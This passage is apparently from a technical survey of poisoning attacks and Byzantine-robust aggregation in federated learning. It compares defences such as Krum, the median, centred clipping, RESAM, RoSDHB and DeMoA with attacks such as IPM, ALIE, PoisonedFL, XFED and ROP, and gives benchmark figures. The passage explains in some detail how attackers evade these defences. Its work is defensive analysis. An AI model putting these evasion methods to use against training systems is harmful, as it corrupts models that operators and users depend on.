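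Rules such as Krum and the median limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean but do not ensure that the two point the same way, according to *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Xie, Koyejo and Gupta exposed this weakness in 2019 with the inner product manipulation (IPM) attack, in which attackers send a negative multiple of the honest mean. The plain mean is harder to reverse because the attackers' updates must be more than (n − f)/f times as long as the honest mean, where f of the n clients are attackers (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*). That factor is 2.5 for two attackers among seven clients and 4 for 20 among 100. A norm bound may catch updates that long, but it has no effect on an update of −0.10 times the honest mean.

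### Small shifts in a million coordinates

Also in 2019, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg argued that an update can do harm without looking very different from honest ones. Their attack, ALIE, shifts each coordinate by an amount that is small compared with the variation among honest clients' updates.

The earlier example with a million coordinates helps explain why this works. Honest updates there are about 10 from their mean and, because they deviate in unrelated directions, about 14 apart. Suppose 20 of 100 clients all send the honest mean shifted by 0.005 in every coordinate, which is half a standard deviation. Their update is 5 from the honest mean and about 11 from each honest update. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum gives it a better score than any of them.

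If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and send values half a standard deviation from the honest mean, all on the same side, the plain mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation in each coordinate. That is a total distance of 1 when a typical honest update lies 10 from the honest mean. If the honest clients differ only through batch noise, the noise left in the mean of 80 of them has about the same length (10/√80 ≈ 1.1), so the server could easily miss the shift in a single round. The coordinate-wise median moves three times as far, by about 0.3 standard deviations if the honest values are normally distributed. It moves by the same amount whether the Byzantine values are half a standard deviation out or a million, but larger values are easier to detect.

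Distance limits can also miss harmful updates. In the 2021 paper that introduced DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also studied malicious updates that stay no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A distance limit loose enough to accept every pair of honest updates must accept these too. In the seven-number example, this constraint would keep the attackers' values between 0.7 and 1.4. With a million coordinates, attackers have much more room, since an update 10 away from the honest mean is still only about 14 from each honest client's update. Twenty attackers who agree on a direction can then move the plain mean by 2, and knowing the reference point used in the server's test can help them further.

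### When honest updates are lopsided

Many rules give the most weight to the region where updates lie closest together. When clients' data differ, that region can be far from the honest mean. For example, five of nine honest clients might send −0.3 for a rare word's parameter while the other four send 0, which makes the median −0.3. If two Byzantine clients also send 0, six of the eleven values are 0, so the median becomes 0. The attackers sent the same value as four honest clients, so no test of this round's values could distinguish them from those four.

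Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found dense, off-centre groups of this kind among honest updates on image data. They built an attack that places malicious updates inside the group, assuming the attacker sees all honest updates. The table compares the model's accuracy under this attack with its lowest accuracy under any of six earlier attacks, including ALIE and IPM.

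| Rule | CIFAR-10, earlier attacks | CIFAR-10, skew attack | FEMNIST, earlier attacks | FEMNIST, skew attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6% | 42.9% | 62.1% | 22.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 48.3% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 53.6% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 39.4% |
| Centred clipping | 51.0% | 50.7% | 72.1% | 18.9% |
| DnC | 60.8% | 59.2% | 75.4% | 17.6% |

On FEMNIST, with 20% of clients Byzantine, DnC was the best of these rules under earlier attacks and the worst under the new one. The coordinate-wise median lost only three more points of accuracy than under earlier attacks, which is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the new attack was barely stronger than the old ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because honest updates are less skewed there. The new attack's advantage over the old ones also shrank when they made the clients' data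 more alike. Their comparison has no run without an attack, so it ranks the attacks but does not show how much each one reduced accuracy in total.

Nearest-neighbour mixing had greatly improved worst-case results in earlier tests, but it did not stop this attack. On a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, the median with mixing reached 57.1% accuracy under the strongest of three earlier attacks and 39.6% under the new one.

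### Hidden and crude attacks in one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image sets. The table gives average accuracy across the defences on MNIST when clients send single gradients. Min-Max is Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main distance-limited attack.

| Attack | Similar data | Differing data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% |
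| Each attacker reverses its own gradient | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| IPM | 67.3% | 42.1% |
| ALIE | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| Copying one honest client | 95.9% | 91.2% |

ALIE and Min-Max did moderate damage when clients had similar data and were the most harmful attacks in the table when the data differed. This fits the geometry, because when honest updates are more spread out, a malicious update can deviate further without standing out. Copying an honest client is the hardest attack to detect and did the least damage. But accuracy over all classes would barely fall if the model lost something it could learn from only a few clients, such as the rare word.

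On CIFAR-10 the attacks ranked quite differently. Averaged over all settings, random noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, while ALIE lowered it only to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's small effect to its formula for the size of the shift, which gave values too small for this dataset. The averages also include weak defences, which makes crude attacks look stronger than they would against a good aggregation rule.

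The same benchmark partly supports the pattern in the seven-number example. On MNIST, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all had lower average accuracy under attack than the plain mean, which had 62.4%, but all five beat the plain mean on CIFAR-10. FLTrust was the best defence on both datasets, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, but its server had data from the same distribution as the clients, which is the most favourable case for it.

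### Errors that add up over rounds

A time-coupled attack keeps its errors in the same direction every round so that they accumulate. If the aggregate is 0.12 too low in every round, training settles where the honest clients' mean gradient is 0.12 instead of zero. If the error changed sign at random between rounds, it would act like batch noise and mostly average out.

Suppose the attackers move one coordinate by one unit per round and the honest clients do not correct it. If every move is in the same direction, the coordinate has moved 1,000 units after 1,000 rounds. If the direction has a 10% chance of flipping each round, the coordinate typically ends up only about 95 units from where it started, or about 39 units if the chance is 40%.

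*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* measured how often earlier attacks cancel their own effect by flipping the signs of their updates between rounds. The experiment used MNIST and the trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. Under an attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% of the signs in the malicious updates flipped per round for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error stayed high. Later the rate rose above 40% and the model recovered, even though the attackers could see every genuine client's local model. The timing alone doesn't prove that the flips caused the recovery, since an attack that reacts to genuine updates will become more erratic as those updates get noisier.

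Better evidence comes from PoisonedFL, an attack in the same paper that keeps its direction fixed. On five datasets it defeated eight defences, including Multi-Krum, norm bounding, FLTrust and FLDetector, and often left the model no better than random guessing. It needed no knowledge of the defence or of honest clients' updates. The paper also tested a detector that looks for clients whose updates keep the same signs over many rounds, but a slightly less consistent version of the attack evaded it and was almost as effective. Clients that upload optimizer state can also put a persistent bias in that state.

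Most earlier attacks assume that malicious clients communicate during training. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) dropped that assumption in *XFED*. Each of their attackers sees only its own data and the global models the server sends out. They report that, on six datasets, the attack got past eight defences and outperformed six existing attacks. They acknowledge that trusted data on the server can mitigate such attacks, but object that keeping client data there violates a basic principle of federated learning.

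However, the attackers in the scenario that Mouri and colleagues describe share an objective, because the same malware infects every device and sets that objective in advance. The results are evidence that attackers needn't talk to one another during training, but don't show what clients with unrelated aims would do.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

In the example with a million coordinates, attackers at distance 10 from the honest mean move the plain mean by 2 if they are 20% of the clients, but by only 0.01 on average if they are 0.1%. If the server samples clients each round, the attackers take part in fewer rounds and move the mean further in each of those, but the average shift stays the same.

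Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that real systems are much closer to the second case. They simulated networks of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 participating in each round. With the proportions of attackers they consider realistic, no attack on a robust rule reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of three datasets. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss was below one point in most settings. To check whether damage accumulates slowly, they ran the strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than five points.

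They conclude that norm bounding, which needs little more computation than plain averaging, is enough for such networks. On FEMNIST with 10% attackers, it lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean. They also found that capping how much data each client may contribute was very effective against attackers who only falsify data.

The economic argument against this kind of attack is also fairly persuasive. An attacker who buys phones pays about $25 for each and has to break into every one. The attacker must then avoid anti-malware checks and keep the attack code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with such access could make money more directly by stealing logins.

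The results for the plain average need more caution. Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by the model's best accuracy in any round. They also write that once the server selects even one compromised client, the plain average stops all further learning. The high accuracies reported earlier for plain averaging may therefore partly reflect training before the first attack rather than recovery afterwards. The paper also gives two different figures for the loss on FEMNIST with 0.01% attackers, ten points in its introduction and about two in its results section. Neither problem affects the argument for using a norm bound.

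The main dispute is over how hard it is for an attacker to add malicious clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* points out that one laptop can imitate many phones with emulators, so an attacker could control 20% of clients without hacking millions of devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out, and say that an operator who can't do so should fix that before deploying federated learning. Mouri and colleagues agree that verification may catch fake clients and consider malware on real phones more plausible. The low estimates of the percentage of malicious clients come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices. They seem reasonable for a service with strong device checks, but there is little reason to rely on them for an open network where anyone can register a client.

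In their newer case for lower threat levels, Chen and colleagues underestimate the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds. They put it at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, if the server draws 10% of clients per round, but that is the chance of drawing one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with ten of 100 clients has at least one in a draw of ten about 67% of the time, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time. A time-coupled attack doesn't need consecutive rounds anyway, and PoisonedFL still worked when only some of the clients took part in each round.

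The risk of hidden attacks in small federations is still unclear. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that falsified data had no effect on federations of large organisations, even with plain averaging, but they did not test arbitrary updates from one of those organisations. In a federation of 20 hospitals, one hospital sending such updates would be enough to make hidden attacks a more serious concern than in a network of phones.

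### What a fair test needs

Published evaluations often make defences look better than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar et al., 2025) surveyed 50 defence papers and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, which it describes as "intrinsically robust", and 40% used simplistic attacks.

A fair test starts with an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and tunes the attack to it, separately for each dataset. An untuned attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, as ALIE's one-point effect on CIFAR-10 shows. The test should still include crude attacks, since random noise did far more damage in the same experiments. It also helps to include attacks that the defence's designers did not have in mind. Yue and colleagues note that many defences claim to make no assumptions about the attacker but make them implicitly. For example, a filter based on length relies on attackers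 changing the length of their updates.

One group of researchers considered attackers who split into groups, send decoys or change methods between rounds, and found no existing defence that was reliable in every scenario. Their own defence switches between several rules. They also designed an attack that did 5 to 15% more damage than earlier ones. A defence's worst result is therefore more informative than its average, but it is only a lower limit on the possible damage, because a better attack may exist.

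Tests should draw each round's clients at random from the whole population, so that the number of attackers varies. Many attack papers put a fixed number of malicious clients into every round, which Chen and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. Testing several attacker shares of the population, say from 0.1% to 20%, would give operators of both phone networks and hospital federations results that apply to them. Khan and colleagues set the share at 20% by default to stay comparable with earlier work, although Shejwalkar, a co-author, had argued for far lower figures. Test clients should also have differing data and take several local steps if clients in the real system will. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, most defences did better with local steps than with single gradients, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

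Runs have to be long enough for small errors to accumulate. Plotting accuracy over the whole run is better than reporting only the best or final accuracy. The best round is a poor summary of a run, and final accuracy can mislead because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an attack's success may rise and fall during training. The comparison also needs a run without an attack, to show how much the defence itself reduces accuracy, and runs with the plain mean and a simple norm bound. Separate results for each class and for clients with unusual data would show harm that isn't visible in overall accuracy.

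## What changes when clients send momentum instead of gradients?

Within a single round, a small steady push looks just like batch noise. Over many rounds they differ, because only the noise keeps changing direction. A server can exploit this difference if each client sends client momentum, a running average of its own gradients, instead of its newest gradient. The aggregation rule then compares vectors in which much of the noise has cancelled.

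### Why the server must know who sent what

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved that aggregation rules without memory can leave an error that further training cannot remove. Their proof constructs two training problems that a server using such a rule cannot tell apart.

Consider two problems in which 100 clients train a model with one weight, w. In the first, every client is honest. A client's gradient is usually w, but in 4% of cases its random batch gives w − 5. The average gradient is w − 0.2, so the best weight is 0.2. In the second, 80 honest clients always send w, so the best weight is 0. The other 20 are Byzantine. An average of about four of them send w − 5 in each round, and the rest send w.

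If the attackers also copy the random variation, the server receives the same mix of values in both problems, so any weight it outputs is off by at least 0.1 in one of them. In general, the excess loss is at least of order δV/μ, where V is the variance of the batch noise and μ is the curvature of the loss.

The server can quickly tell the two problems apart if it records which client sent each update. After 1,000 rounds of the first problem, every client has sent w − 5 about 40 times. After 1,000 rounds of the second, 20 clients have sent it about 200 times each and the other 80 have never sent it.

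This works only if the same clients remain Byzantine across rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different clients can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, but this is little help in an open network where anyone can easily create new accounts.

The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the clients' names are shuffled within each round. This includes server-only momentum applied to the output of a rule such as the median, because averaging past aggregates doesn't record which client sent which update.

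The theorem proves that, on specially constructed problems, a lasting error remains, which becomes unbounded only as μ approaches zero. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that attackers can make any such rule diverge. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) therefore treats the theorem as a reason to use information from past rounds, without claiming that every memoryless method fails on every problem. Larger batches also reduce V, and the error with it, but they require more computation.

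### How much noise momentum removes

Suppose a client's gradient is the true gradient plus noise of variance V, independent from round to round. After many rounds its momentum is

m_t = (1−β)(g_t + βg_{t−1} + β²g_{t−2} + …).

The variances of independent terms add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The variance of the momentum is therefore

(1−β)² · V · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = V · (1−β)/(1+β).

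Momentum multiplies the standard deviation by √((1−β)/(1+β)), which reduces it to 0.23 of its original value at β = 0.9 and 0.07 at β = 0.99. A plain average of 19 and 199 gradients, respectively, would give the same reductions. A constant shift does not shrink, because the weights add up to 1.

An ALIE attack that shifts every gradient by half a standard deviation is hard to see in one round. In the momentum, the same shift is 2.2 standard deviations at β = 0.9. An attacker who knows about the momentum will use a smaller shift, which also limits the damage. If the honest spread σ comes only from batch noise, the limit κσ² on a rule's squared error falls by a factor of 19.

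Clients have to average their gradients over rounds before the server aggregates them. This order matters for the median but not for the plain mean, since the mean of the clients' momenta equals the momentum of their mean gradient. In the earlier example, ALIE moved the median by about 0.3 standard deviations in every round, and averaging those medians on the server would keep the full 0.3 shift. If the clients average first and the attackers adjust their shift to the smaller spread, the median moves by only about 0.07 of the original standard deviation.

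Momentum should also help when noise is skewed, even if no client is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 clients and batches of one image, on data where each class was half as common as the one before. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the classifier reached only 75% accuracy because it learned just the two most common classes. All the clients had the same mix of data, so each client's average over many rounds would have included the rare classes in proportion to their frequency.

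### Why differences between clients' data remain

Now suppose client i's gradient also differs from the honest mean by a fixed vector hᵢ because its data are different. A running average of hᵢ is still hᵢ. If G is the root-mean-square length of these vectors, the honest spread satisfies

σ² = G² + V · (1−β)/(1+β).

| β | Spread with noise 2 and heterogeneity 1 | Spread with noise 1 and heterogeneity 2 |
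|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 2.01 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.00 |

Momentum halves the spread in the first case and barely changes it in the second. The floor κG² from the earlier guarantees does not change.

Honest clients with unusual data may even fare worse with momentum, because averaging out noise exposes any client whose updates consistently differ from the rest, whether it is an attacker or not. Suppose a hospital's gradient lies at distance 2 from those of otherwise similar clients whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Without momentum, noise sometimes brings the hospital's update close to the others. At β = 0.9, the noise is so much smaller that the same distance is almost nine standard deviations, and a rule such as Krum may exclude the hospital in every round.

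### RESAM and the cost of a long memory

A client's momentum averages its current gradient with gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. The average age of these gradients is β/(1−β) rounds, which is nine rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. If the model has changed a lot over those rounds, the momentum is a poor estimate of the current gradient.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* analyses this trade-off in RESAM, a framework that combines client momentum with a robust aggregation rule. The proof tracks drift, the distance between an honest client's momentum and the honest average, and deviation, the distance between that average and the true gradient. A higher β reduces drift, which limits how far attackers can shift the aggregate, but increases deviation. The theorem balances the two by setting β = √(1 − 24ηL), where η is the learning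 rate and L bounds how fast the gradient can change. For ηL = 0.001, this gives β = 0.988. With smaller steps, old gradients stay accurate for longer, so β can be higher.

RESAM rates an aggregation rule by a coefficient λ. The rule's output must lie within λ times the largest distance between any two honest updates, measured from the honest mean. After T rounds, the expected squared gradient is at most of order

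√( (V/T) · (1/(n−f) + λ²(n−f)) ).

This limit goes to zero as T grows, for any f below n/2. Hidden errors can then slow training but cannot hold it at a fixed distance from a stationary point. Karimireddy and colleagues had proved a similar result, with δ in place of λ²(n−f), but the rule they designed for it, centred clipping, was guaranteed only for up to about 10% Byzantine clients. RESAM covers Krum with n − f − 1 neighbours, both medians and the trimmed mean.

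For 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, λ is 2.2 for Krum and 0.5 for a rule that averages the most compact group of n − f updates. Taken literally, the bound implies that Krum needs about 18 times as many training rounds. It would be unwise to choose a rule on this basis, because with a fixed share of attackers, λ²(n−f) grows with the number of clients for every possible rule, while the δ in the earlier bound does not. The growth probably comes from measuring against the distance between the two honest clients that are furthest apart.

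The theorem also assumes that all honest clients draw from the same data. Without that assumption, the error no longer goes to zero, even with newer methods. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) have clients average their momentum a second time before compressing and sending it. They prove that this roughly halves the variance when β is close to 1, but their bound still contains a term of order κG².

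Halving the variance with a second average is also less of a gain than it seems, because ordinary momentum with a larger β does almost as well. At β = 0.9, the second average lowers the variance from 5.3% of V to 2.6%, but doubles the average age of the gradients from nine rounds to 18. Ordinary momentum with β = 0.947 has the same average age and a variance of 2.7% of V.

### What the experiments found

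*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) was the first large test of client momentum. It covered 736 training configurations, each run five times, with six defences and two attacks, ALIE and IPM. In every case where an attack lowered the best observed accuracy by at least 20%, client momentum raised it, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. These are best accuracies over a whole run, so they may hide later declines.

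El Mhamdi and colleagues describe their method as increasing the variance. This is consistent with the derivation above because they leave out the factor 1−β, and omitting it scales up both the noise and the mean. At β = 0.9, their momentum has 2.3 times the noise of a single gradient but ten times the mean, so the noise relative to the mean still falls to 0.23 times its value for a single gradient.

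The RESAM experiments compared training without momentum (β = 0) and with high momentum (β = 0.99) on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five Byzantine clients among 15 and 25, respectively. With high momentum, the robust rules reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. Without momentum, attackers could do serious damage, most visibly with ALIE. Momentum did not help a weak rule on CIFAR-10, where a filter based on the length of the updates did equally badly at both settings.

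Those results come from clients with similar data. Malinovsky and colleagues have since extended the theory to differing data and to Muon, an optimizer that evens out a momentum matrix's strength across directions before each step. Clients send momentum, and the server combines it with a robust rule, then applies Muon's transformation. In simulated federated training on CIFAR-10, the tested Muon version was more accurate under attack than SGD, normalized SGD or sign-based updates. It also did better than the two SGD variants on a small language model. These comparisons are more informative about the step after aggregation than about client momentum.

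Their guarantee still has an error floor that depends on heterogeneity. It uses plain distances instead of squared ones, and in that form the factor multiplying the honest clients' disagreement cannot in general be less than one half. The guaranteed error therefore does not go to zero as attackers become rarer.

### What the server can recover from two messages

A client that sends momentum doesn't hide its newest gradient from a server that stores the previous message. Rearranging the momentum formula gives the implied gradient:

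g_t = (m_t − βm_{t−1})/(1−β).

Suppose β = 0.9 and a client's last message was 1.00. If it now sends 0.95, the implied gradient is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.1 = 0.5. If it sends −1.00, the implied gradient is −19, which is implausible when other clients' gradients are around 1. Honest momentum can change only slowly, so the server can detect a client that suddenly reverses its message.

But the formula gives exactly one gradient for any two messages, whether or not the client is honest. The server can only check whether that gradient looks plausible, using the same distances, angles or trusted data as before. A client that trains correctly on flipped labels can pass this check, and so can one that invents a vector within the normal batch noise.

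Checking the implied gradient can still help clear an honest client. Suppose a software fault produces one gradient of 100 where normal gradients are about 1. The fault immediately adds about 10 to the client's momentum, and the excess stays above 1 for another 21 rounds. A server that checks only the momentum may exclude the client throughout. The implied gradients would show one bad value followed by normal ones.

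The check needs exact messages and a known β. If compression or rounding changes each message by up to e, the error in the implied gradient can reach 19e at β = 0.9 and 199e at β = 0.99. The check also assumes that the client updates its momentum only when it reports to the server, since otherwise several unseen gradients lie between two messages.

### RoSDHB: the server does the averaging

The server can avoid this reconstruction by collecting gradients and keeping a separate momentum for each client. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RoSDHB that works this way to save communication. In each round, the server picks k of the d model parameters at random, and every client sends its gradient for only those k. For each client, the server multiplies the values by d/k to make up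 for the missing ones, sets the other coordinates to zero and updates the client's momentum. It then applies a robust rule to all the momenta.

All clients use the same random selection of coordinates, so two honest clients with the same gradient send the same numbers. With separate selections, their updates would differ even though their gradients match. Compression still adds noise, because a sampled coordinate is too large and an unsampled one is zero, but the momentum averages that noise out over rounds.

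The server now has both the gradient and the momentum, and no client can misreport the averaging. Without compression, however, an attacker can still set its momentum to any vector m_t by sending the gradient that produces it. RoSDHB inspects only the momenta, so it would not detect that such a gradient was extremely long. A server could limit each gradient's length before averaging, which would cap how far any client's momentum can move in one round.

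With D for how far the loss starts above its minimum, Gupta and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient is at most

45D/(ηT(1−κB²)) + 216κG²/(1−κB²).

Only the first term vanishes with time. The constant 216 makes the second term far too large to predict actual errors. For κ = 1/3, G = 0.3 and B = 0, it allows a gradient length of 2.5, compared with 0.17 in the earlier calculation with exact, uncompressed gradients.

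In experiments with ten honest clients and one or three attackers using IPM, RoSDHB was more accurate than Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method for compressed updates. On MNIST, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy when clients sent at most a tenth of their coordinates, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On CIFAR-10, it reached over 70%, compared with about 44%. Stronger compression made RoSDHB more vulnerable to attackers, as the theory predicts.

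The proof assumes that clients compute gradients on all their data, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used batches. Gupta and colleagues leave the case where clients take several local steps per round to future work. Their server stores 2(n+1) vectors, each the size of the model, where n is the number of clients. For 100 clients and ten million parameters, this takes about 8 GB.

### DeMoA: counting the clients that are absent

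Client momentum works only if clients take part in more than one round. A phone that takes part once has only one gradient, so it has nothing to average. If its momentum starts at zero and β = 0.9, it sends a tenth of that gradient, which is just as noisy relative to its length as the full gradient. Sampling also brings back the risk that Byzantine clients, though a minority overall, outnumber the honest ones in a round.

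*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, ICML 2026) presents DeMoA, a method for handling rounds that happen to sample a disproportionate share of Byzantine clients. The server stores the latest momentum from every client and applies the robust rule to all n vectors, fresh and stored. If 20% of all clients are Byzantine, 20% of the vectors come from Byzantine clients, regardless of who takes part in that round.

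Let p be the chance that the server samples a given client, and α the weight of a new gradient. The momentum changes as follows:

- sampled client: mᵢ ← (1−αp)mᵢ + αgᵢ
- absent client: mᵢ ← (1−αp)mᵢ

With α = p = 0.1, a client's stored vector shrinks by 1% per round, and about once every ten rounds the client adds 10% of a new gradient. These balance, so for a steady gradient the stored vector equals it on average. If the server instead left absent clients' vectors unchanged and multiplied the others by 1−α, the random timing of participation would add more variance.

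Some timing noise still remains. At α = p = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 21% of the gradient's length, so honest clients with identical data store different vectors just because the server sampled them at different times.

The main test trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and a participation rate of 10%, so one client took part per round on average. With independent sampling, Byzantine clients outnumber honest ones in about one round in 12. FedAvg, with or without client momentum, collapsed within the first pass over the data, even when a robust rule replaced the average. DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings across five attacks. A competing method designed for partial participation was usually stable but less accurate.

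The collapse of FedAvg is not very surprising, because no rule can compare updates when only one arrives. DeMoA's main figures use centred clipping, and it did poorly with some other aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues say that the combination of participation rate and Byzantine share exceeded those rules' breakdown points. Since DeMoA holds the Byzantine share at 20%, the harm from low participation probably comes from timing noise and outdated gradients.

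Their theorem keeps the error floor at order cδG², where c measures the quality of the rule, however low the participation rate. It requires

δ < 1/(60c(B² + α(1−p))).

Otsuka and colleagues call this mild because the limit stays above zero as p falls. With their example value of c = 10, and B = 0, α = 1 and p = 0.1, the limit allows only 0.19% Byzantine clients. To cover the 20% in the experiment, α would have to be below about 0.009. The stored vectors would then average over more than 1,000 rounds.

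Training quality suffers mainly from staleness. A client with a 10% chance of selection returns every ten rounds on average, and in the meantime the server uses a gradient computed on an older model. If 100 of a million phones take part per round, the average wait is 10,000 rounds. The server also keeps counting a Byzantine client's last message while that client is away, though the message's length slowly shrinks.

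With DeMoA, clients send no extra data, but the server must store one vector for every client in the population. For a model with ten million parameters, each vector takes about 40 MB, so the server would need 40 TB for a million phones, and the robust rule would have to process all of it in every round. The theorem also assumes that every client takes part in the first round. If most clients have never reported, their stored vectors are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is zero and the model does not change. A group of twenty hospitals that sometimes miss a round could easily meet these conditions, but a network of phones could not.

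## What happens when the attacker knows the reference point of the test?

Client momentum makes honest updates less noisy, but the server still has to choose a reference point to measure them from. Krum and the median find their centre among the current round's updates, some of which come from attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues instead used the aggregate from the previous round. Attackers can't move this point during the round, because the server fixes it before anyone sends a new update, but they can find out where it is.

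### How centred clipping works

Let v be the previous aggregate and mᵢ the momentum that client i sends. Centred clipping takes each client's difference from v, shortens it to at most a radius τ, and averages:

new aggregate = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

An ordinary norm bound is the special case v = 0. In the seven-number example, suppose v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5. The honest differences from v are −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the rule doesn't change them. The attackers' two tens each differ from v by 9, which the rule reduces to 0.5. The aggregate is 1.0 + 1.1/7 = 1.16, compared with an honest mean of 1.02. The attackers would have moved it as far by sending 1.5 instead of 10. If they send 0.6, no difference exceeds τ and the rule returns the plain mean, 0.90.

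The result depends heavily on the reference point v. If v, the previous aggregate, had been 5, all five honest differences would shrink to −0.5 and the new aggregate would be 4.79, still far from the honest values. The server can repeat the calculation within a round, using each result as the next v, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass was often enough.

A pass of centred clipping takes on the order of n · d operations, because it doesn't compare clients with each other. It also keeps every client's update, so an honest client with unusual data can still move the aggregate by up to τ/n. In the digit experiment where the model trained with the median learned only the two most common classes, the imbalance did not affect centred clipping. On CIFAR-10, centred clipping had the best accuracy in almost all of the original tests, including those with the ALIE and IPM attacks.

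The original guarantee covers δ up to 0.1. Let ρ² be an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and x̄ the honest mean. After one pass, the expected squared error is at most

29δ · E‖v − x̄‖² + 4000δρ².

With one Byzantine client among 25, the second term alone allows an error of nearly 13ρ, so the bound is too loose to indicate the actual error. Peng and colleagues prove a bound for any δ below one half, but only if v is no farther from the honest mean than the farthest honest update is. The radius must also be a specific multiple of that largest distance, such as four times the distance at δ = 0.2. Shi and colleagues also assume a starting point within σ of the honest mean. A server can't check these conditions without knowing which clients are honest.

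### Recovering the reference from two models

The server doesn't have to send v to anyone, but this doesn't keep it secret. With plain momentum steps, the model changes by

w_t = w_{t−1} − η · v_t,

where v_t is the aggregate that will serve as the next reference. A client that has received both models can rearrange this:

v_t = (w_{t−1} − w_t)/η.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a weight drops from 2.0000 to 1.8843. The aggregate for that weight was 1.157, the unrounded result of the example above. An attacker can calculate this without access to the server or knowledge of other clients' updates.

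A client that doesn't know the learning rate η still learns the aggregate's exact direction, but not its exact length. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) considers the learning rate easy to predict. A client that missed a few rounds gets only the sum of several aggregates, though at high β these are probably similar. The server could make recovering the aggregate harder by transforming it before updating the model, but the server has to publish some model for clients to train on.

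### Measuring distance from the old aggregate

Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping had done well against ALIE and IPM partly because those attacks perturb the current honest mean, while the server measures updates from the previous aggregate. They call this the mismatch between target and reference.

Suppose the honest mean lies 3 units ahead of the reference point v, and the clipping radius τ is 1. If an attacker adds a sideways push of 1 to the honest mean, its update is √10 ≈ 3.16 from v. Clipping shrinks that difference to length 1, leaving a forward component of 0.95 and a sideways component of 0.32, so the update helps the honest clients more than it harms them. If the attacker adds the same push to v instead, the update stays within the radius and the server accepts it unchanged. Its sideways component is then about three times as large as in the first case, and it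 has no forward component.

Centred clipping also ignores direction. It treats two updates at the same distance from v the same way, whether they point towards the honest mean or away from it. Özfatura and colleagues' relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP) attack exploits both weaknesses by staying near the old aggregate and pushing roughly at right angles to it.

Testing angles against the same reference would not have helped. The table shows the average cosine with the old aggregate on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data and the server used centred clipping.

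| τ | Momentum | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Honest mean | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | Poisoned | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Honest mean | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Poisoned | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

By this measure, the honest clients look more suspicious than the attackers at every setting, because the attackers copy the old aggregate and then change it, while honest clients compute their momentum from data. The old aggregate also contains the attackers' earlier changes. These figures don't apply to FLTrust's angle test, which uses an update from the server's own data as its reference point.

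An update that is too close to the old aggregate might be a clue to an attack. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, honest updates lie about 10 from their mean, so an update within 1 of the old aggregate would be very unusual. An attacker could add random noise to look normal, but clipping would shrink the malicious part of the update along with the noise. Client momentum weakens this clue because it moves honest updates closer to the old aggregate too.

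### How a poisoned reference limits the correction

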